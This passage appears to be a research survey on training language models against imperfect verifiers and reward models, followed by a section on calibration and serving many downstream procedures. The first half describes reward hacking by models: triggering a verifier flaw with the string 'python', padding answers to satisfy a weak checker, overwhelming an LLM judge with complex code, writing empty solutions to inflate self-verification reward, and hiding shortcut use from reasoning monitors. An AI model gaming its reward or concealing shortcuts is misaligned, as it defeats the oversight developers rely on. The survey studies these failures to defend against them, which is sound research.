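Pass@k training can put the most weight on the prompts where the verifier's approval is the least reliable sign of a correct answer. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

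*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a verifier that accepts every right answer and a few wrong ones. The model's task is to apply a table of replacement rules. The verifier checks only the last pair in the final answer, so it misses earlier mistakes.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20% | 1% |
| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | 2% | 2% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 9% | 67% |
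| Weight in pass@16 training | 0.39 | 10.1 |

An answer the verifier accepts is less likely to be right on the hard prompt because right answers are so rare there. The verifier isn't worse at judging that prompt, since it accepts 2.0% of the wrong answers there and 2.5% on the easy prompt.

A developer who trains on the verifier's verdicts observes success rates of 22% on the easy prompt and 3% on the hard one. The pass@16 weight, $16(1-p)^{15}$, is then about 26 times as large for the hard prompt as for the easy one. Wrong answers get 16% of the credit on the two prompts under ordinary training and 54% under pass@16 training. With perfect labels, the hard prompt would still get about 24 times the weight, but all the credit would go to right answers.

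Real accuracy can rise at the same time. If training keeps the ratio of right to wrong answers among those the verifier accepts, as the ideal KL-penalized solution does, the share of right answers on the hard prompt could rise from 1% to 33%. The other 67% would be wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Before training, 16 attempts produce no accepted answer 61% of the time, and the system can then report that it failed. After training, it would almost always return an accepted answer, even though about two-thirds of those answers would be wrong.

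Training for best-of-N has the same problem if it uses the selector's scores. An overrated answer ranks at the top, where the training weight is largest. Converting scores to ranks doesn't help, because the overrated answer still comes first.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) give some evidence from real training in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained Qwen3-4B without an answer key by treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. These labels are least reliable on hard problems, where the model's answers disagree. Before this training, the model's pass@16 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 35.5%. Ordinary training on the majority labels lowered it to 14.9%, while a pass@k version lowered it to 27.0%. The calculation above wouldn't suggest that the pass@k version would do less damage. Unlike a verifier with a fixed flaw, though, majority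 labels change as the model does.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that the damage a verifier does in training depends less on how often it errs than on what kind of error it makes. Random errors usually just slow training. When Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without flips.

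A systematic error can be far worse, because the model can learn to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python". Pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean verifier. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The model must also produce the trigger by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

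Whether a model learns an exploit also depends on how many prompts share it. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this on 64 prompts. The verifier always accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so its error rate stayed fixed while the number of prompts sharing the same wrong answer varied. Training made a wrong answer more common if it was accepted on many prompts and less common if it was accepted on few. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rejections on some prompts also make the answer less likely on the others. Roughly, a wrong answer spreads if the verifier accepts it more often than it accepts the model's answers overall. Hard prompts lower that overall rate, which should make exploits spread more easily.

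*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an example of such an exploit. A model had to name the features that determined a decision, and a weakened verifier checked only whether the named features were sufficient. After 150 training steps, the model might list eight features when three were enough. Its score on new cases reached 0.94, while its true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact verifier raised the true reward to 0.87.

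Some flawed verifiers do little harm. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which incomplete programming tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems didn't fall, and the model didn't exploit the gaps more over 800 steps.

### Frozen and updated verifiers

Updating the verifier with fresh evidence can prevent much of the damage. Reddy M and Karmakar first tested this on a generator that searches rather than learns. The generator had to find a hidden program made of four arithmetic operations, and its true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which its program gave the right output. At each of 250 steps, it tried 16 small changes and moved to the one the verifier scored highest. The learned verifier scored programs without running them, using only their length and which operations and pairs of operations they contained.

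| Verifier | Final true reward, average of 40 tasks |
|---|---|
| Sound (runs the program) | 0.87 |
| Learned, then frozen | 0.18 |
| Learned, updated every 25 steps | 0.30 |

The generator got stuck within about 15 steps on a program that the frozen verifier overrated. Each verifier update ran 25 of the programs that the generator had visited and retrained the verifier on the results. These updates kept the generator from staying stuck, but the verifier was still too simple to recognize most good programs.

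A larger replication used about ten billion possible programs and three kinds of search, one of which detected updates and moved to programs that the verifier hadn't yet learned about. The frozen verifier overrated the final programs by 0.26 to 0.28, and the updated one by at most 0.04. For one kind of search, updating didn't raise the true reward (0.207 with updating, 0.211 without). This search kept comparing new scores with an outdated one, and once the researchers corrected that, updating helped there too.

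They then ran real reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model in the opening example, for 400 steps. Every 25 steps, they retrained the two updated reward models on labels for 10% of recent answers. One reward model's labels came from running the tests, and the other's came from a language-model judge.

| Source of the training reward | Final score from that source | Final reward from real tests | Peak reward from real tests |
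|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Updated with a judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Updated with test results | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Real tests on every answer | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Updating with test results achieved most of the final reward of full testing with about a tenth as many test runs. Updating with a judge's labels helped less because the judge also makes mistakes. These results come from a single run of each method, with a deliberately weak reward model. Even the model trained on real tests ended a third below its peak, so reward hacking can't explain all of the decline in the other runs.

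Reddy M and Karmakar hoped the updates would also help detect hacking. They expected the reward model's error on freshly tested answers to rise and fall with the amount of hacking, but the two were almost uncorrelated.

They compare the frozen model's collapse with the *over-optimization* curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. In that work, too, the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while the true reward peaked and then fell.

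Which answers a developer should test is less clear. In the larger program-search experiment, 300 labels on programs the verifier had picked helped more than 3,000 labels on random programs. This advantage disappeared on real Python code.

### Training the verifier along with the model

Training a model and its verifier together can keep the verifier from falling behind. Li and colleagues used one set of weights to answer problems and verify answers. When at least 60% of the model's answers to a problem agreed, they treated the majority answer as correct and also used it to train the verifier. When fewer than 40% agreed, the verifier checked the leading candidates, and they skipped the problem in training if none passed. The verifier lost more reward for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

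They also ran a version in which the verifier stayed frozen. On the 2025 AIME, the results were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Trained with a frozen verifier | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Trained jointly with its verifier | 18.2% | 47.0% |

The frozen verifier made more mistakes as the generator improved. Joint training also trains the shared weights to check mathematics, which may account for some of the gain.

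Sharing weights between a model and its verifier can also make the model worse. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), simple joint training lowered a model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, by about 19 points over 400 steps. A model with a separate verifier can earn more reward only by changing its answers, but one that shares weights with its verifier can also earn more because the verifier becomes more lenient. The reward does not favor better answers over this leniency.

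A verifier rewarded for matching real test results doesn't gain from being lenient, but it can still earn more when solutions are easy to judge. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a loop in which the generator writes empty solutions and the verifier earns a high reward for correctly marking them wrong. Because the same model plays both roles, it raises its total reward by writing worse solutions. The loop can arise when the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions.

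Li and colleagues' safeguards address the leniency problem, since the verifier learns mostly from problems with reliable majority answers. But those answers still come from the model. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which every reward of this kind collapsed on large training sets by roughly 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues made a single pass through 14,000 problems, or about 440 batches, so their runs may have been too short to reveal this.

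Theory also supports training a verifier on the answers it will face. When a verifier rejects a step in a solution, the generator tries something else, and the new attempt may contain errors that never appeared in the training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Verify to Amplify* that a verifier trained only on interactions between the generator and an expert can accept wrong steps much more often than one trained on the situations its own verdicts create. In the worst case, the ratio of these error rates grows in proportion to the complexity of the verifier class. Their method needs an expert, or a set of known correct solutions, to label those situations.

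### Scoring the final answer by the true reward

The most direct remedy is to let the selector pick the answer but not set the reward. Chow and colleagues do this in their best-of-N training, and Wu and Raghunathan do it in their verifier loop. On the hard prompt from the calculation above, suppose the system makes 16 attempts and returns one of the accepted answers at random:

| Hard prompt | Success according to the verifier | Real success |
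|---|---|---|
| At the start | 38.6% | 12.9% |
| Right answers rise from 1% to 2% | 48.0% | 24.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers rise from 2% to 3% | 48.0% | 12.0% |

Training on the verifier's verdicts rewards a model equally for right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Training on real success rewards only the right ones and slightly penalizes the wrong ones, because another accepted wrong answer can displace a right one. The model then learns to avoid answers that its verifier wrongly accepts. This also fits the model to its selector's mistakes, which is useful as long as the deployed system keeps the same selector.

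It requires a trustworthy reward during training, such as an answer key or a complete set of tests. Where neither exists, the "true" reward is usually another model or a human rating with errors of its own.

### Repairing the selector and checking it from outside

Developers can also repair a selector when they find an exploit. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, reports that an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the language model judging them. Adding a check on the style of the agent's output stopped the exploit.

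Such repairs may cover only the weaknesses that someone has found. *AdvJudge-Zero*, one set of experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey, retrained judges on short strings that made them accept wrong answers. This prevented all eight collapses that such strings had caused, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. Occasional access to a perfect verifier also has limits. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, with one used every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

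To check whether a repair worked, a developer needs an evaluator that has no influence on training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of stronger models. Two models learned to answer medical and scientific questions, each from a different judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the stronger judge's newly credited criteria, with no upward trend. Gupta and Joshi report that this share rose from 39% to 65% for the weaker judge. The better judge therefore reduced reward hacking but did not end it, and the judge's own scores could not have revealed the difference.

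Wahi points out that new test questions and new evaluators catch different problems. New questions can show that a model has memorized cases, but if the same judge marks them, they won't expose a shortcut that works on that judge whatever the question. A second judge may expose it, unless both have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges make such similar errors that they amount to about two independent votes. An evaluator can also gradually lose its independence if developers keep using its results to decide which model to keep or when to stop training.

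A model's written reasoning can also be separate evidence, but training on that reasoning can make it less reliable. Google reported in October 2026 that penalizing written reasoning reduced a model's mentions of shortcuts more than its use of them.

The outside evaluator should check answers after selection, at the number of samples the deployed system will use. In the best-of-N example, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 single answers will include no worthless ones. But if the system picks the best of 256, nearly a quarter of the answers that reach users are worthless.

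## Can one model serve many downstream procedures?

One forecaster can serve many users, even unknown ones, if its probabilities match how often events happen. Language models have no comparable guarantee. Developers can still train one model for a mixture of procedures, tell it which procedure applies, or tune a shared model separately for each. Experiments so far have tested only parts of these strategies.

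*Calibration* is the property that lets one forecasting model serve many downstream procedures. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on.

### A rain forecast for two people

Suppose Ann loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella and 2 by getting wet, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above 50%. Ben also loses 1 point by carrying an umbrella, but he loses 10 by getting wet in his suit, so his threshold is 10%. Each day has a 5%, 30% or 80% chance of rain, and the three are equally common.

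A model trained on Ann's costs alone only has to put each day's chance of rain on the right side of 50%. Forecasts of 5%, 5% and 95% do this as well as the true chances. But if Ben relies on these forecasts, he leaves his umbrella at home on days with a 30% chance of rain, which costs him 3 on average instead of 1.

| Forecasts for the three kinds of day | Ann's average cost | Ben's average cost |
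|---|---|---|
| True chances: 5%, 30%, 80% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Trained for Ann: 5%, 5%, 95% | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| Ann's forecasts, recalibrated: 17.5%, 17.5%, 80% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Overall frequency every day: 38% | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Recalibration replaces each forecast with how often it rained on the days that received it. Ben then always carries his umbrella, which is the best he can do with these forecasts. He still does worse than he would with the true chances, because recalibration can't restore the distinction between 5% and 30% days. Calibration makes a forecast safe to act on, but a forecaster also needs accuracy, since forecasting 38% every day is calibrated too and doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet.

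### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is how much a user could have gained, in hindsight, by consistently replacing one action with another. With the forecasts trained for Ann, Ben would have saved 0.50 a day by taking his umbrella whenever he left it at home. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, write it as

$$\max_{\sigma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\sigma(a(p)), y) - U(a(p), y)\,\big].$$

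Here $a(p)$ is the action the user takes after a forecast of $p$, $U$ is the payoff when the outcome is $y$, and $\sigma$ is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it unchanged.

Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who trusts the forecasts has any swap regret, whatever that user's options and payoffs. If it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, the action that is best for a 30% chance of rain is best on those days. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 40% forecast, some user will take a precaution on those days that wasn't worth it.

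Many users are unaffected by such an error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives 40% when the real frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. Every forecast is off by 20 points, but a user with a threshold of 50% loses nothing. Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by the largest loss it could cause any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

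*Decision calibration* is a weaker requirement than full calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced it as the requirement that users can correctly compute the average loss of their decision rules from the forecasts. In a later version, the forecasts must be right on average over the days when a user takes the same action. Suppose the chance of rain is always 20%, but the forecasts alternate between 5% and 35%. Ann never carries an umbrella, so the forecasts meet this requirement for her because they average 20%. They don't meet it for Ben, who leaves his umbrella at home when the forecast is 5%, which is too low. The forecaster therefore has to choose which users the guarantee covers, and it applies to their average losses rather than to individual decisions.

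### Users the forecaster doesn't know

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a weather forecaster who publishes a probability each day without knowing who will use it. The weather can follow any pattern, even one designed to defeat the forecaster. The paper proves that minimizing a single measure of error, such as squared error, can't guarantee low regret for every user. Calibration can guarantee this, but it takes many days of forecasts to reach.

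*U-calibration* compares each user only with the best fixed action in hindsight, such as always carrying an umbrella. For yes-or-no events, Kleinberg and colleagues show that considering users with a single threshold, like Ann and Ben, is enough, because no other user's worst-case regret is more than twice as large. Their algorithm draws each forecast at random around the past frequency of the event. If the forecasts weren't random, an adversary could make it rain whenever the forecast was at most 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

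Comparing a user's choices with a single fixed action misses some errors. In another of Hu and Wu's examples, the forecast chance of rain is 25% on half of the days, when it never rains, and 75% on the other half, when it always does. A user who wears a light jacket at 25% and carries an umbrella at 75% may do better than with any fixed choice. But the user still has swap regret, because going without the jacket would have been better on every 25% day.

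Roth and Shi (2024) showed in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* that a forecaster can keep swap regret low for all users without full calibration. When the forecast is a single number, each action is best over some range of forecasts, such as 0% to 10% for leaving Ben's umbrella at home. It is enough that the forecasts are right on average over such ranges. The table gives average regret or error after $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

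| Goal | Rate |
|---|---|
| Full calibration, one number | no faster than about $T^{-0.472}$ |
| Low regret against a fixed action, one number | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Low swap regret, one number | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Low swap regret, two numbers | $T^{-3/8}$ |
| Low swap regret, three or more numbers | $T^{-1/3}$ |

When the forecast is a single number, Roth and Shi's bound on regret grows with the number of actions a user can choose from. For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu removed that dependence and showed that every user's average swap regret over $T$ rounds is at most about $\log T/\sqrt T$.

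### Omniprediction

Practical predictors also use features, such as air pressure, so a fixed action is a weak standard of comparison. *Omnipredictors* (2021) sets a higher one. It fixes a class of models, such as all linear ones, and a family of losses. For every loss in the family, a user who applies a suitable formula to the omnipredictor's output must do almost as well as the best model in the class for that loss. The formula leaves the predicted probability unchanged for squared error and rounds it to 0 or 1 for absolute error.

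*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out that a decision maker can therefore choose the loss after training, without training another model. An omnipredictor also avoids some of the harm from misspecification, because it has to nearly match both the best linear model for accuracy and the best one for the decision. It can match both because it doesn't have to be linear itself.

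One way to build an omnipredictor is *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be right on average within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Garg, Jung and colleagues, 2023) gave the first efficient algorithm for data that arrive one round at a time. Its bound on average regret against linear models shrinks like $T^{-1/8}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many rounds. The paper also gave a less efficient algorithm whose bound shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$ against a finite set of yes-or-no models.

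Most of these results assume that a user's loss is linear in the predicted quantities. That fits a user who cares only about averages, but not one who would accept a lower average return to avoid a large loss. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) handles such users by predicting additional quantities in which the nonlinear loss is approximately linear. The paper also defines *decision swap regret*, which combines the two standards. For each action, it measures how much better the user would have done by following some model from the benchmark class on the days when they took that action.

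### The price of serving everyone

A user with a private algorithm can sometimes do much better than the general guarantee. For squared error, predicting the past average keeps total regret to about $\log T$, but earlier U-calibration algorithms can incur about $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 days, ignoring constants, that is about 9 compared with 100. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, attribute the difference to the random noise in the earlier algorithms' forecasts. If it never rained during those 10,000 days, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm would still have at least a 12% chance of forecasting certain rain on each of days 2 to 101. Frongillo and colleagues instead add noise that shrinks as data accumulate. Their forecaster simultaneously keeps regret to about $\sqrt T$ for every bounded loss that U-calibration covers and about $\log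 T$ for the smooth ones.

More possible outcomes also require more rounds or more computing time. For $K$ outcomes, the calibration methods that Kleinberg and colleagues cite have average error of about $T^{-1/(K+1)}$. With ten outcomes, halving this error takes about 2,000 times as many rounds. Roth and Shi's $T^{-1/3}$ rate avoids that slowdown, but the computing time still grows exponentially with the number of predicted quantities. The general bounds of Lu and colleagues also grow exponentially with the dimension of the outcome.

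Finally, users have to respond to the forecasts in a known way. Most of the guarantees assume that users treat the forecast as the true probability and choose the best action for it. For forecasts of three or more numbers, Roth and Shi's $T^{-1/3}$ result also requires that users' choices change gradually with the forecast and that the forecaster know the maximum number of actions.

Bairaktari and colleagues show that exact responses also make the guarantee impossible to check from data. If every forecast in a sample is slightly different, a user could in hindsight have chosen the best action for each outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster seems to cause regret. The paper proposes that users round the forecasts before responding, so that each rounded value occurs many times.

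### Samples instead of forecasts

A language model usually gives its user a sampled answer instead of a list of probabilities. Suppose a model can narrow many questions down to two possible answers, and the likelier one is right 60% of the time. How often it should write the likelier answer depends on the procedure:

| Target | Share of samples with the likelier answer | Success with one attempt | Success with eight checked attempts |
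|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Eight checked attempts | 51% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Equal mixture of both | 67% | 53% | 98.3% |
| Calibration | 60% | 52% | 99.3% |

The calibrated model is almost the best possible for eight attempts but loses 8 points with one attempt. A user who sees its probabilities can recover those points by picking the more likely answer, much as a user of an omnipredictor applies a formula to its output. A vote over many samples also recovers them. For short answers, a lower sampling temperature, which favours the most probable words, can do so with a single sample.

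Some language models are calibrated in this sense. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all the wordings that give the same answer. For nearly all the base models tested, this total roughly matched how often the answer was right when the models answered immediately. When they reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Fine-tuning can also worsen calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average across six models but increased calibration error by 13.1%.

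The guarantees for forecasts don't transfer to language models, even calibrated ones. These guarantees require an outcome that is one of a few possibilities and eventually becomes known, such as whether it rained. A request for an essay has no such outcome, and a reward model's score measures quality rather than whether an event happened.

### Training over a mixture

A developer who can't predict the procedure can train for a weighted average of several. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a familiar target already does this for repeated attempts. If $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, then

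$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Maximizing $\log p$ therefore trains for every number of attempts at once, with less weight on larger numbers. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. *RL2ML* (2026) describes the version for a limited number of samples. If a model writes 16 answers, averaging the update over the correct ones, rather than over all 16, trains for the sum up to $k=16$. The resulting weights on each problem are:

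| Success rate per attempt | 1% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@16 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| Mixture of pass@1 to pass@16 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Unlike pass@16, the mixture keeps a substantial weight on easy problems, but training on it can still lower pass@1. In the earlier example of two interfering prompts, a small step on the mixture of pass@1 through pass@8 lowers pass@1.

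*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixture of reasoning lengths on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers cut each chain of reasoning off at budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, had the model answer at each point, and rewarded the average result. The shorter budgets add little computation because they reuse the beginning of the same reasoning. The model did better than one trained with GRPO at every budget tested. A version trained only for the 8,000-token budget also beat GRPO at every budget, because of other changes to the algorithm. The mixture itself helped mainly at small budgets.

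Training on a mixture of budgets may be unnecessary when the budgets are close together. Tang and colleagues trained for pass@8 and still saw large gains at pass@100. *ReMaRL* (2026) tested this for diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several calls to the model. The policy trained for a given number of calls was generally the best at that number, but policies trained for other numbers could come close. Bai and colleagues found that training on a mixture of agent scaffolds also helps with unfamiliar scaffolds.

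### Telling the model its budget

If the procedure is known when a request arrives, the prompt can include it. In the two-answer example, the model could then always give the more likely answer when it has one attempt and split its answers almost evenly when it has eight. It would reach 60% with one attempt and 99.6% with eight, the best result in each column.

In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a question-answering agent that is told how many web-style searches it may make. At first, they gave the agent a running count of its remaining searches and gradually lowered the allowance from five to one. They then removed the count and gave only the total at the start. In this stage, they sampled allowances from one to five, with extra training on those where accuracy was lowest.

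With up to five searches, the agent based on Qwen2.5-7B answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative. It also benefited from search limits not used in training. On one benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to 42% with eight, while the strongest baseline levelled off at around 37%.

Training only on the weakest search budgets improved results when the agent had few searches but worsened them when it had many. Sampling all budgets equally gave weaker results when searches were few. Sun and colleagues also rewarded the agent for using fewer searches when its answer was correct. Without this reward, a smaller model's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 37.5% to 34.8%, so knowing the budget doesn't explain all of the gains.

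No published experiment seems to give a language model a label stating how many answers the system will sample, or whether a vote or a verifier will choose among them. Such labels also wouldn't help against an attacker, because the attacker won't disclose a plan to retry. A developer worried about the worst of many replies would have to make the model safe under every label.

### Tuning a shared model for each procedure

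A developer can also leave the shared model unchanged and tune something small for each procedure, such as the prompt. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, show with a simple example why the best prompt depends on the procedure:

| | Question 1, one sample | Question 2, one sample | Average, one sample | Average, vote of ten |
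|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% | about 63% |
| Prompt 2 | 62% | 62% | 62% | about 77% |

They found the same reversal with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on MATH, where one prompt was best for votes among a few answers and another for votes among more. They then chose the prompt and the number of samples together, for both voting and best-of-N, on six tasks, two of them synthetic. This increased the reward, after subtracting the cost of sampling, by up to 25% over choosing them separately. About 5,000 model calls were enough to find good settings, partly because the 32 answers from one vote can be reused as four votes of eight.

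*Adapters* allow larger changes than prompts. They are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. Mahajan and colleagues trained five adapters together for pass@5, and each adapter writes one of the five answers. In the two-answer example, two adapters could each give a different answer, so one of the two checked attempts would always be correct, while two samples from the calibrated model include the correct answer 76% of the time.

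On Sudoku puzzles, the five adapters raised pass@5 from 74.2% to 80.3%. A single adapter five times as large stayed at 74.2%, so the extra weights don't explain the gain. On 44% of the puzzles, only one of the five adapters found the solution. This suggests that adapters on the same frozen model can learn different behaviour. A developer could keep one for single attempts and another for voting, but Mahajan and colleagues trained their adapters for only one procedure.

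An untuned base model is an appealing starting point because its probabilities are often better calibrated, but each adapter would then have to supply the alignment training it lacks. Mahmud and colleagues' model had already been instruction-tuned, and no published experiment seems to compare separate adapters on an untuned model with a mixture or with a model that knows its procedure. Each adapter also needs its own safety testing. This is manageable for three procedures, but a developer covering all 243 of Bai and colleagues' scaffolds would have 243 adapters to test.
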